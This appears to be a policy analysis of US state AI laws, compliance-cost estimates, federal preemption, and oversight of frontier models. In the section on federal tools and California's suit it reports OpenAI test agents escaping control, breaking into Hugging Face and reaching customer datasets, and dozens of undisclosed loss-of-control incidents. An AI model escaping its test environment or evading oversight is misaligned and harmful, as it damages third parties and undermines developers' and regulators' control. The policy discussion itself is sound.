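The number of bills introduced, which people who want preemption usually quote, greatly overstates the burden on companies. About one in eight of the 2025 bills became law, and many of the rest would not have affected companies anyway. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* counted 223 bills on the public sector, its largest group. Deepfake laws dominated the ones that governors signed, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), and a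 software company has to do little to comply with a law against faking nude photographs.

The narrowest count, 20 laws, is a better guide to what companies face. But it doesn't measure how demanding each law is, and one law like Colorado's could easily cost companies more than the other 19 together.

### The estimate for California

The most detailed official estimate is for regulations that California's privacy agency completed in 2025. They require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess risks to people's privacy, and let people opt out when software makes important decisions about them. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the original estimate prepared for the state, put the first-year cost at about $3.5 billion. That includes $835 million for the rule on automated decisions, which is the part most like an AI law.

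*How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) explains where the $835 million came from. The economists assumed that a programmer costing $91.14 an hour would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes. At the midpoint of 300 hours, that is $27,342 per business. California's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, but not all of them use software to make important decisions, so the economists averaged three scenarios in which the rule applied to a quarter, half or all of them. The average is about 30,500 businesses, which at $27,342 each comes to roughly $835 million.

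The result depends heavily on how many businesses the rule covers:

| Share of businesses covered | Number of businesses | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,233 | $143 million |
| 25% | 13,082 | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1.43 billion |

The California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed the rule to software that replaces, or largely replaces, human decision-making, and estimated that 10% of businesses would have to comply. If each later year costs 15% to 30% as much as the first, as the economists assumed, the ten-year total is between $336 million and $529 million. The agency's own estimate is $448 million. The estimated cost fell partly because the final rule covers less. But the agency cites only its own "knowledge and expertise" for the 10% figure, and each additional percentage point would add about $14 million to the first-year cost.

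The agency expects all the regulations together to cost $4.8 billion over ten years. Cybersecurity audits account for 71% of that and the rule on automated decisions for only 9%, so the total is a poor measure of what regulating AI costs. The agency estimates the benefits at $282 billion, but these come from reduced cybercrime, so they don't help to justify the rule on automated decisions.

Business groups think the state's figures are too low. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, published an analysis pointing out that the original estimate covered wages and contractors but not how businesses and customers would react, such as a lender that might stop using software that had let it approve loans more cheaply. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, adds that outside engineers charge about $395 an hour, more than four times the official rate. That objection is fair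 for small firms without programmers.

His ten-year totals, however, appear to be about ten times too high. Using the official inputs, he puts the cost of the automated-decision rule at $18 billion to $28 billion. But $835 million for the first year plus $125 million to $250 million for each of the next nine comes to between $2 billion and $3.1 billion. He also had three language models estimate the hours the rule would take in its first year, but their estimates varied too widely to be much help, from 80 to 730.

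### The estimates for Colorado

The best-known figure for Colorado is a forecast that its 2024 AI law would lead to 40,000 lost jobs in 2030. It comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report from the Common Sense Institute, a research group that promotes free enterprise. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can compare the forecast with what happened.

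The authors assumed, rather than estimated, that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six of the industries it affected most, including finance, health care and housing. They then used an economic model to work out the consequences. They chose 1% partly because they had little data, and considered it conservative. If the true figure were 0.1%, the model would presumably give about 4,000 lost jobs.

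Another calculation in the same report suggests that 1% is too high. For the use of AI in hiring and managing staff, the report assumes the law would raise companies' spending on personnel software by up to 10%, or $99.4 million. The model estimates that this would result in 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. At the same ratio, 40,000 lost jobs would imply about $2.7 billion in extra costs a year. The ratio differs between industries, so this is only a rough check. Still, California, which has a much larger economy, expects its rules on automated decisions and risk assessments to cost a combined $107 million or so a year. California's rules are narrower, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

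Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) then extended the Colorado study to the whole country. They wrote that the institute "projects" a 1% fall in productivity in Colorado, and that a similar fall nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs. But Young and colleagues had taken the 1% from a study of Florida, which they said relied solely on an assumption.

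The Chamber's lower figure, 92,000 lost jobs, comes from slower investment in AI by small businesses. It too assumes that Colorado's requirements apply nationwide. That would be a uniform standard rather than differing state laws, so the model would presumably predict the same losses if Congress enacted the requirements.

### Investment and product launches

Young and colleagues also cite research by Jia, Jin and Wagman, who found that after the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, venture capital deals there fell by at least 17% relative to the United States, and the average deal raised up to 40% less. Applying those percentages to venture capital in Colorado gives 328 to 764 fewer jobs in 2030. Young and colleagues reached 30,359 by applying the 40% to growth in the state's entire technology sector, which is a much stronger assumption.

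The European evidence is a good reason to worry about strict rules but a poor argument for uniform ones, because the GDPR replaced differing national laws with a single law for the whole EU. The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, also relies on European evidence, citing an EU-funded study in which compliance makes up 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. An App Association staff member conceded to S&P Global that the full economic impact of the state patchwork "remains uncertain".

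Much less evidence comes from the states themselves. Colorado ranked fifth in the country for venture capital in 2024, the year it passed its AI law, but the law was not yet in force. California's law on frontier models has applied since January 2026, and developers have kept releasing models there, although they might have released some sooner without the law.

States worry about driving companies away. *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) asked Colorado's legislators to delay the law for a year, partly to avoid putting the state at a competitive disadvantage. The Associated Press reported in June that governors elsewhere had vetoed or otherwise derailed broad AI bills they thought too onerous for the industry, and that legislators had then proposed narrower ones. Competition between states therefore limits how strict their laws become, even without action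 by Congress.

### How much the differences matter

A company can often avoid much of the work of complying with differing state laws by following the strictest one everywhere. Microsoft did something like this in 2019, when it promised all its American customers the main rights in California's new privacy law. Crenshaw and Richards complain that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". If they are right, a company pays to comply with one strict law rather than 50 different ones.

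This works less well when laws require different things. If one state requires employers to warn applicants that software will score them, and another requires a person to review every rejection, an employer hiring in both states must do both.

States also copy one another. CCIA, which complains about fragmentation, notes in *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that legislators "often borrow or mimic" other states' bills. In the first half of 2026, 14 states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products, and Brennen found that most built on the laws California and New York had passed the year before. The laws require companies to warn users that a chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm. They differ more on age checks and parental supervision, where bills with Republican support tend to be stricter. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation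 Tracker* (2026) describes the rules as "increasingly fragmented", but that description covers nearly 100 bills, most of which have not become law.

### Large developers and small firms

Under the November principles, rules should not favour large companies. State laws on frontier models largely avoid this problem, because their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a company can easily afford another form or lawyer, but has more reason to fear a rule that delays a model or makes the company retrain one.

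Small firms are more likely to face rules on how they use AI or on products they build with it. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, argues that large companies can manage the cost of differing laws while start-ups cannot afford it. California's figures support the general point that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. The agency expects its regulations to cost a small business about $15,800 a year after the initial expense, and a typical business about $19,750. The small-business figure is 0.8% of revenue for a firm with sales of $2 million, while the typical figure is about 0.01% for a firm with sales of $200 million.

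Crenshaw and Richards overstate the point when they use the figure of nearly $16,000 to suggest that a coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts at most 27,659 small businesses among those covered. Almost half of all covered businesses qualify because they meet a $28 million revenue threshold, which few coffee shops do. The Chamber also reports that a third of small businesses would reduce their use of AI if they faced rules like California's or Colorado's. That is a reason for concern, although owners may not end up doing what they tell a business lobby they would do.

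Engine says the main problem for start-ups is inconsistency, not any single rule. Suppose a company with ten employees sells hiring software in 12 states that regulate it, and complying with the first state's law takes 300 hours, as in California's estimate. If the other 11 laws are identical and require no more work, the company spends about $27,000 at California's hourly rate. If each of the 11 takes another 30 hours, it spends about $57,000. If each takes another 300 hours, it spends about $328,000.

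The patchwork argument depends on which of these is closest to the truth, and none of the estimates above measures that. They support a modest version of the argument, in which compliance costs money, small firms pay proportionately more, and some differences between states add to that cost. They do not show that the differences lead to the loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs or have noticeably slowed AI. The missing measurement is how many extra hours a company that already complies with the strictest state law needs to comply with each additional one. Researchers could start collecting this data in January 2027, when new AI laws take effect in Colorado and New York, by asking companies to record their compliance hours separately for each state.

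### Could states make their laws consistent themselves?

The governors hope to reduce the differences voluntarily, as states have done before with commercial law. In the early 1950s, two national bodies of lawyers finished drafting the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on matters such as sales, cheques and secured loans. Pennsylvania adopted it in 1953. Every other state except Louisiana had followed by the late 1960s, and Louisiana later adopted most of it. A manufacturer in Ohio can now sell to a shop in Oregon under nearly the same law as at home.

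But that took about 15 years, even though businesses everywhere wanted much the same thing and few voters had strong opinions on the subject. A uniform law on software contracts was completed in 1999, but consumer groups and many state attorneys general opposed it, and only Virginia and Maryland adopted it.

States could probably agree on what counts as a safety incident and accept the same report, much as they agreed on the commercial code. This would save companies work without weakening any state's law. States are less likely to agree on age checks for chatbots, because the parties want different things. The governors' association cannot make legislatures adopt a common text, although a governor can veto a bill that departs from it.

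Preemption would work faster once Congress acted, and no state could opt out. But it would also be costly, because companies and states would have to litigate which laws it displaced. A few years of not knowing whether a state law still applies might cost a start-up as much as complying with it.

Congress has also combined the two approaches. In 2000 it made electronic signatures valid nationwide, but allowed a state to apply its own rules if it adopted a particular uniform law. Every state except New York has adopted that law. Congress could do something similar for AI incident reports by letting states that adopted an agreed text enforce it themselves and overriding the reporting rules of those that didn't. The governors would then have to decide whether a state that wanted a shorter deadline should give it up for consistency, which their standing policy on federalism discourages.

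## Who oversees advanced AI while Congress has not acted?

The governors want the federal government to handle the risks of frontier models. In late 2026, federal officials could test these models if developers agreed, and could block some through export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and buyers. No federal AI law required developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk or report losing control of one.

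### What federal officials can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, examines some new models before their release, but only with the developers' permission. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, describes the tests as partnerships and mentions them alongside developers' voluntary commitments to the White House. CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, and if a test goes badly, it can only advise against release. It also has a lot of freedom over what to publish. In 2025 it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it doesn't have to publish its evaluations of American models that it tests privately.

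OpenAI makes a good case that the testers should be federal. The federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and experts on chemical and biological weapons. To judge whether a model's instructions for a nerve agent would work, a tester has to know the right answer, and a state government such as Indiana's presumably lacks that knowledge.

At the start of June, President Trump signed an order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). OpenAI published its blueprint the day after Trump signed the order, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier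 AI*.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's title fairly describes the result. A developer that has seen the department force a competitor's models off the market has a good reason to volunteer its own for testing, regardless of the order's licence provisions.

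Export controls are legally binding, and someone who wilfully breaks them can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Commerce Department can restrict a single company by letter without making the letter public, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. The department can therefore move quickly, which is useful if a dangerous model is about to spread. But a developer may not know beforehand what would get its model withdrawn, and the public may never find out why a model was withdrawn.

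Export controls are also a poor substitute for safety rules. The department can use them to restrict who receives a technology, but they don't require developers to test models or report accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were running on experimental models in the company's own tests, so a ban on exporting those models would not have prevented the break-in.

The administration has kept most of the June framework secret. In early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise in which officials would publish the level of computation or capability that triggers a review but keep the tests classified. The government already publishes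 such thresholds for computer hardware, so a chip maker can check whether its processor is fast enough to need a licence. An AI developer could similarly learn that its model needs a review without learning the test questions.

The accord that Trump and AI companies signed in late September is only "morally binding", so a judge cannot enforce it. Trump praised the industry afterwards for "tremendous self-policing", Sloan reports. A company that publicly promises outside reviews and then skips them might still be deceiving its customers, which state and federal consumer laws forbid.

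| Federal tool | Does it bind developers? | Who enforces it? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI testing** | No | Nobody; developers take part by agreement | Some evaluations |
| **June order** | No, but the government can press developers in other ways | Nobody directly | The order, but little about how the framework operates |
| **Export controls** | Yes | Commerce Department | General rules, but not necessarily restrictions on one company |
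| **September accord** | No | Nobody | That it provides for internal and external reviews |

If California stopped enforcing SB 53, its law on frontier models, as a gesture of goodwill to Congress, a developer could take down its published plan for managing catastrophic risk and stop sending incident reports to the state. CAISI could ask for the same information, and the Commerce Department could hint at export controls, but no federal official would have to do either. People outside the company might not even notice that the reports had stopped. Developers would still have some obligations abroad, since American companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, but it would be odd for American governors to rely on European regulators for this oversight.

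That gap could be short. Representative Jay Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass a bipartisan AI measure in 2026, and Charles reports that major parts of it had cleared committee and were awaiting a House vote. Congress had not passed it by early December.

### What the states did meanwhile

In September, five governors, all Democrats, issued executive orders or took other steps to set standards for AI, according to Sloan.

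A governor's order has much the same limits as a president's. Governor Moore could tell Maryland's agencies to buy AI only from developers that report safety incidents, but without a statute he could not fine a developer that did not sell to the state. The next governor can also revoke an order without the legislature's approval, and California gets a new governor in January 2027. These orders can control how a state uses AI, but they give the state little power over how a company in another state tests a model.

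State attorneys general have more power because they can use laws that already apply to every business. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes as a demand for transparency and accountability. OpenAI could have ignored the letter, but Alabama, which had joined it, then issued a subpoena. A subpoena is much harder to ignore, and Alabama did not need a law on frontier models to issue one. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

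OpenAI had said the week before that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The slowdown may have done more for safety than any of the letters, but it was voluntary and the company can reverse it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately removes them for experiments, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not properly secured. He also alleges that in the weeks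 before the break-in, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

Bonta relies on two general laws. One, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, so Bonta has to cite a different law or show that OpenAI acted unfairly or deceptively.

The claim of deception looks stronger. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also says the company assured the public that it kept strict control over these tests. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories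 that made its shoes. That precedent helps Bonta because it means a company can be liable for misleading people about how it makes a product, even if there is nothing wrong with the product. OpenAI might answer that it never promised to publish every incident and that most were minor.

Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The usual examples are a polluted river or a blocked road, but California courts have applied the term more broadly. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The July break-in did limited damage,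 so Bonta will probably have to persuade the court that the next accident could be much worse. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other laboratories may help OpenAI against the claim of unfairness, because a judge might hesitate to call an industry-wide practice unfair, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people.

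The penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a violation. If the court counted a million people, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order requiring the company to change its practices.

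That order makes the suit a test of whether general state law applies to AI development. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its risks. Those suits fit the governors' division well because they concern a product that a state's residents were using, whereas the models in California's case were still in testing.

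If the judge ordered OpenAI to isolate its tests better and watch its agents more closely, California would in effect have a rule on AI development for one company, though its legislature had never passed one. The White House wants states to keep their general consumer laws but stop regulating AI development, and this order would use a general consumer law to regulate development. The House's June draft is clearer because it would override only laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, so a suit under the Unfair Competition Law could probably continue.

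The judge might instead accept only the deception claim. States could then use general law against a company's development practices only if the company had made deceptive statements about them, so a developer could protect itself by promising less. If Bonta lost completely, states that had given up their frontier AI laws would have few legal tools left against careless testing.

Even if Bonta wins, a lawsuit is a slow way to regulate AI. He sued four months after the break-in, and the trial could be years away. He also has leverage over OpenAI that most attorneys general lack, because the company's conversion to a for-profit was tied to an agreement with him, as KQED notes.

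### Does government understand AI well enough?

Charles complains that the governors want to regulate something they admit government doesn't understand. The complaint rests on a social media post by Ahmad Shah Mohibi, who wrote that four governors had acknowledged they do not think government understands AI well enough to regulate it. Mohibi paraphrased the governors without quoting them. Stanciuc reports that all four appeared on *Bloomberg This Weekend*, so they presumably said it there.

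The November principles call for independent reviews of advanced models, which suggests the four governors meant by this that government should get help with AI, rather than stay out of it. Governments often work this way. Securities regulators, for example, make companies hire auditors and punish auditors who do the job badly, rather than checking every company's accounts themselves.

But outside reviewers cannot supply all the expertise the government needs. Suppose they report that people using a new model got 12 of 40 steps in making a nerve agent right, compared with 9 for people using a search engine. The reviewers can explain how sure they are of the difference, but someone in government still has to decide whether it is big enough to delay the release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the federal government to set minimum standards for adequate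 safety plans, which would also require expertise.

The objection therefore supports part of the governors' plan. It is easier to gather 200 people who understand frontier models in one federal agency than in each of 50 states. But an insurance commissioner deciding whether a model denied claims unfairly mostly needs to understand insurance.

Even AI companies don't fully understand their models. Boone reports that OpenAI published research this autumn finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable, and Bonta says the company learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face. If officials waited until they fully understood AI, they would be leaving oversight to these companies in the meantime.

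Moore's complaint about Washington concerns money more than knowledge. *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us* (Curi, 2026) reports his view that some of the people who should be protecting the public are profiting from AI. Outside reviewers could have the same conflict of interest if developers paid them. On the speed of change, Moore told Sloan that "the operations might move" but that his values would not. That is a reasonable attitude for a governor, but a company needs to know what the operations are.

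### Preemption before, with or after federal duties

If Congress overrides state laws on frontier models, it must decide whether to do so before it gives developers any federal duties, in the act that creates those duties, or only once they have begun.

Suppose Congress acts on 1 March 2027. If it also creates a federal duty to report incidents, and the Commerce Department gets 180 days to set up the reporting system, as in the FRONTIER Act, federal reporting begins on 28 August. New York's 72-hour reporting rule has been in force since 1 January. Suppose thieves then steal the weights of a frontier model from a developer covered by New York's law. The table shows whether the developer would have to report the theft under an AI law.

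| When state rules end | Theft on 1 June | Theft on 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| **Before Congress creates federal duties** | No report | No report, unless Congress has acted again |
| **On the day Congress creates them** | No report | Report to Washington within 72 hours |
| **On the day they take effect** | Report to New York within 72 hours | Report to Washington within 72 hours |

Preempting state rules first could save developers from spending money on rules that Congress is about to replace. But once companies have the preemption they wanted, they have little reason to support federal duties, and the replacement may never come. Only general laws and the federal tools above would then apply to frontier models. If Congress also suspended rules on the use of AI, as the House voted to do in 2025, people would lose other protections, such as state limits on AI in political advertising and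 on insurers' use of it to decide health claims (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The White House framework would have much the same effect on frontier models. Lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticised it for overriding their safety rules, while technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

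Setting federal rules and preempting state laws in the same act is a fairer bargain, since each side gets something. There would still be nobody to report the June theft to, and that gap could easily last longer. If the Commerce Department were as late with a reporting system as it was with its list of onerous state AI laws, developers would go even longer without a reporting duty. Any developers that disliked the new rules could also extend the delay by challenging them in court.

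Letting state rules lapse only when federal duties begin would reverse that incentive, because a developer that wanted New York's rule gone would have a reason to help the federal system start on time. This would add little burden for developers in this example, since both deadlines are 72 hours. Congress would need to match each state rule with its federal replacement. For instance, New York's reporting rule could end in August while California's requirement to publish a safety plan continued until the federal one applied.

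Under this approach, a duty can take effect before anyone is ready to enforce it. A federal office might open on 28 August with three employees and no way to check whether the reports were true. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a serious federal system also needs independent checks and a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model. Congress could make the handover depend on some of this, for example by keeping state audit rules in force until the department had licensed at least five auditors. Letting the Secretary of Commerce alone decide when the system is ready would be unwise, because a secretary who disliked state AI laws could declare it ready on the first day.

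A later administration might also stop enforcing the federal duties after the state rules have ended. Congress could provide for the state rules to revive in that case, but courts would then have to decide when enforcement had fallen low enough to revive them. It would be simpler to let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties from the start, as the governors ask in their standing policy and the House sponsors propose.
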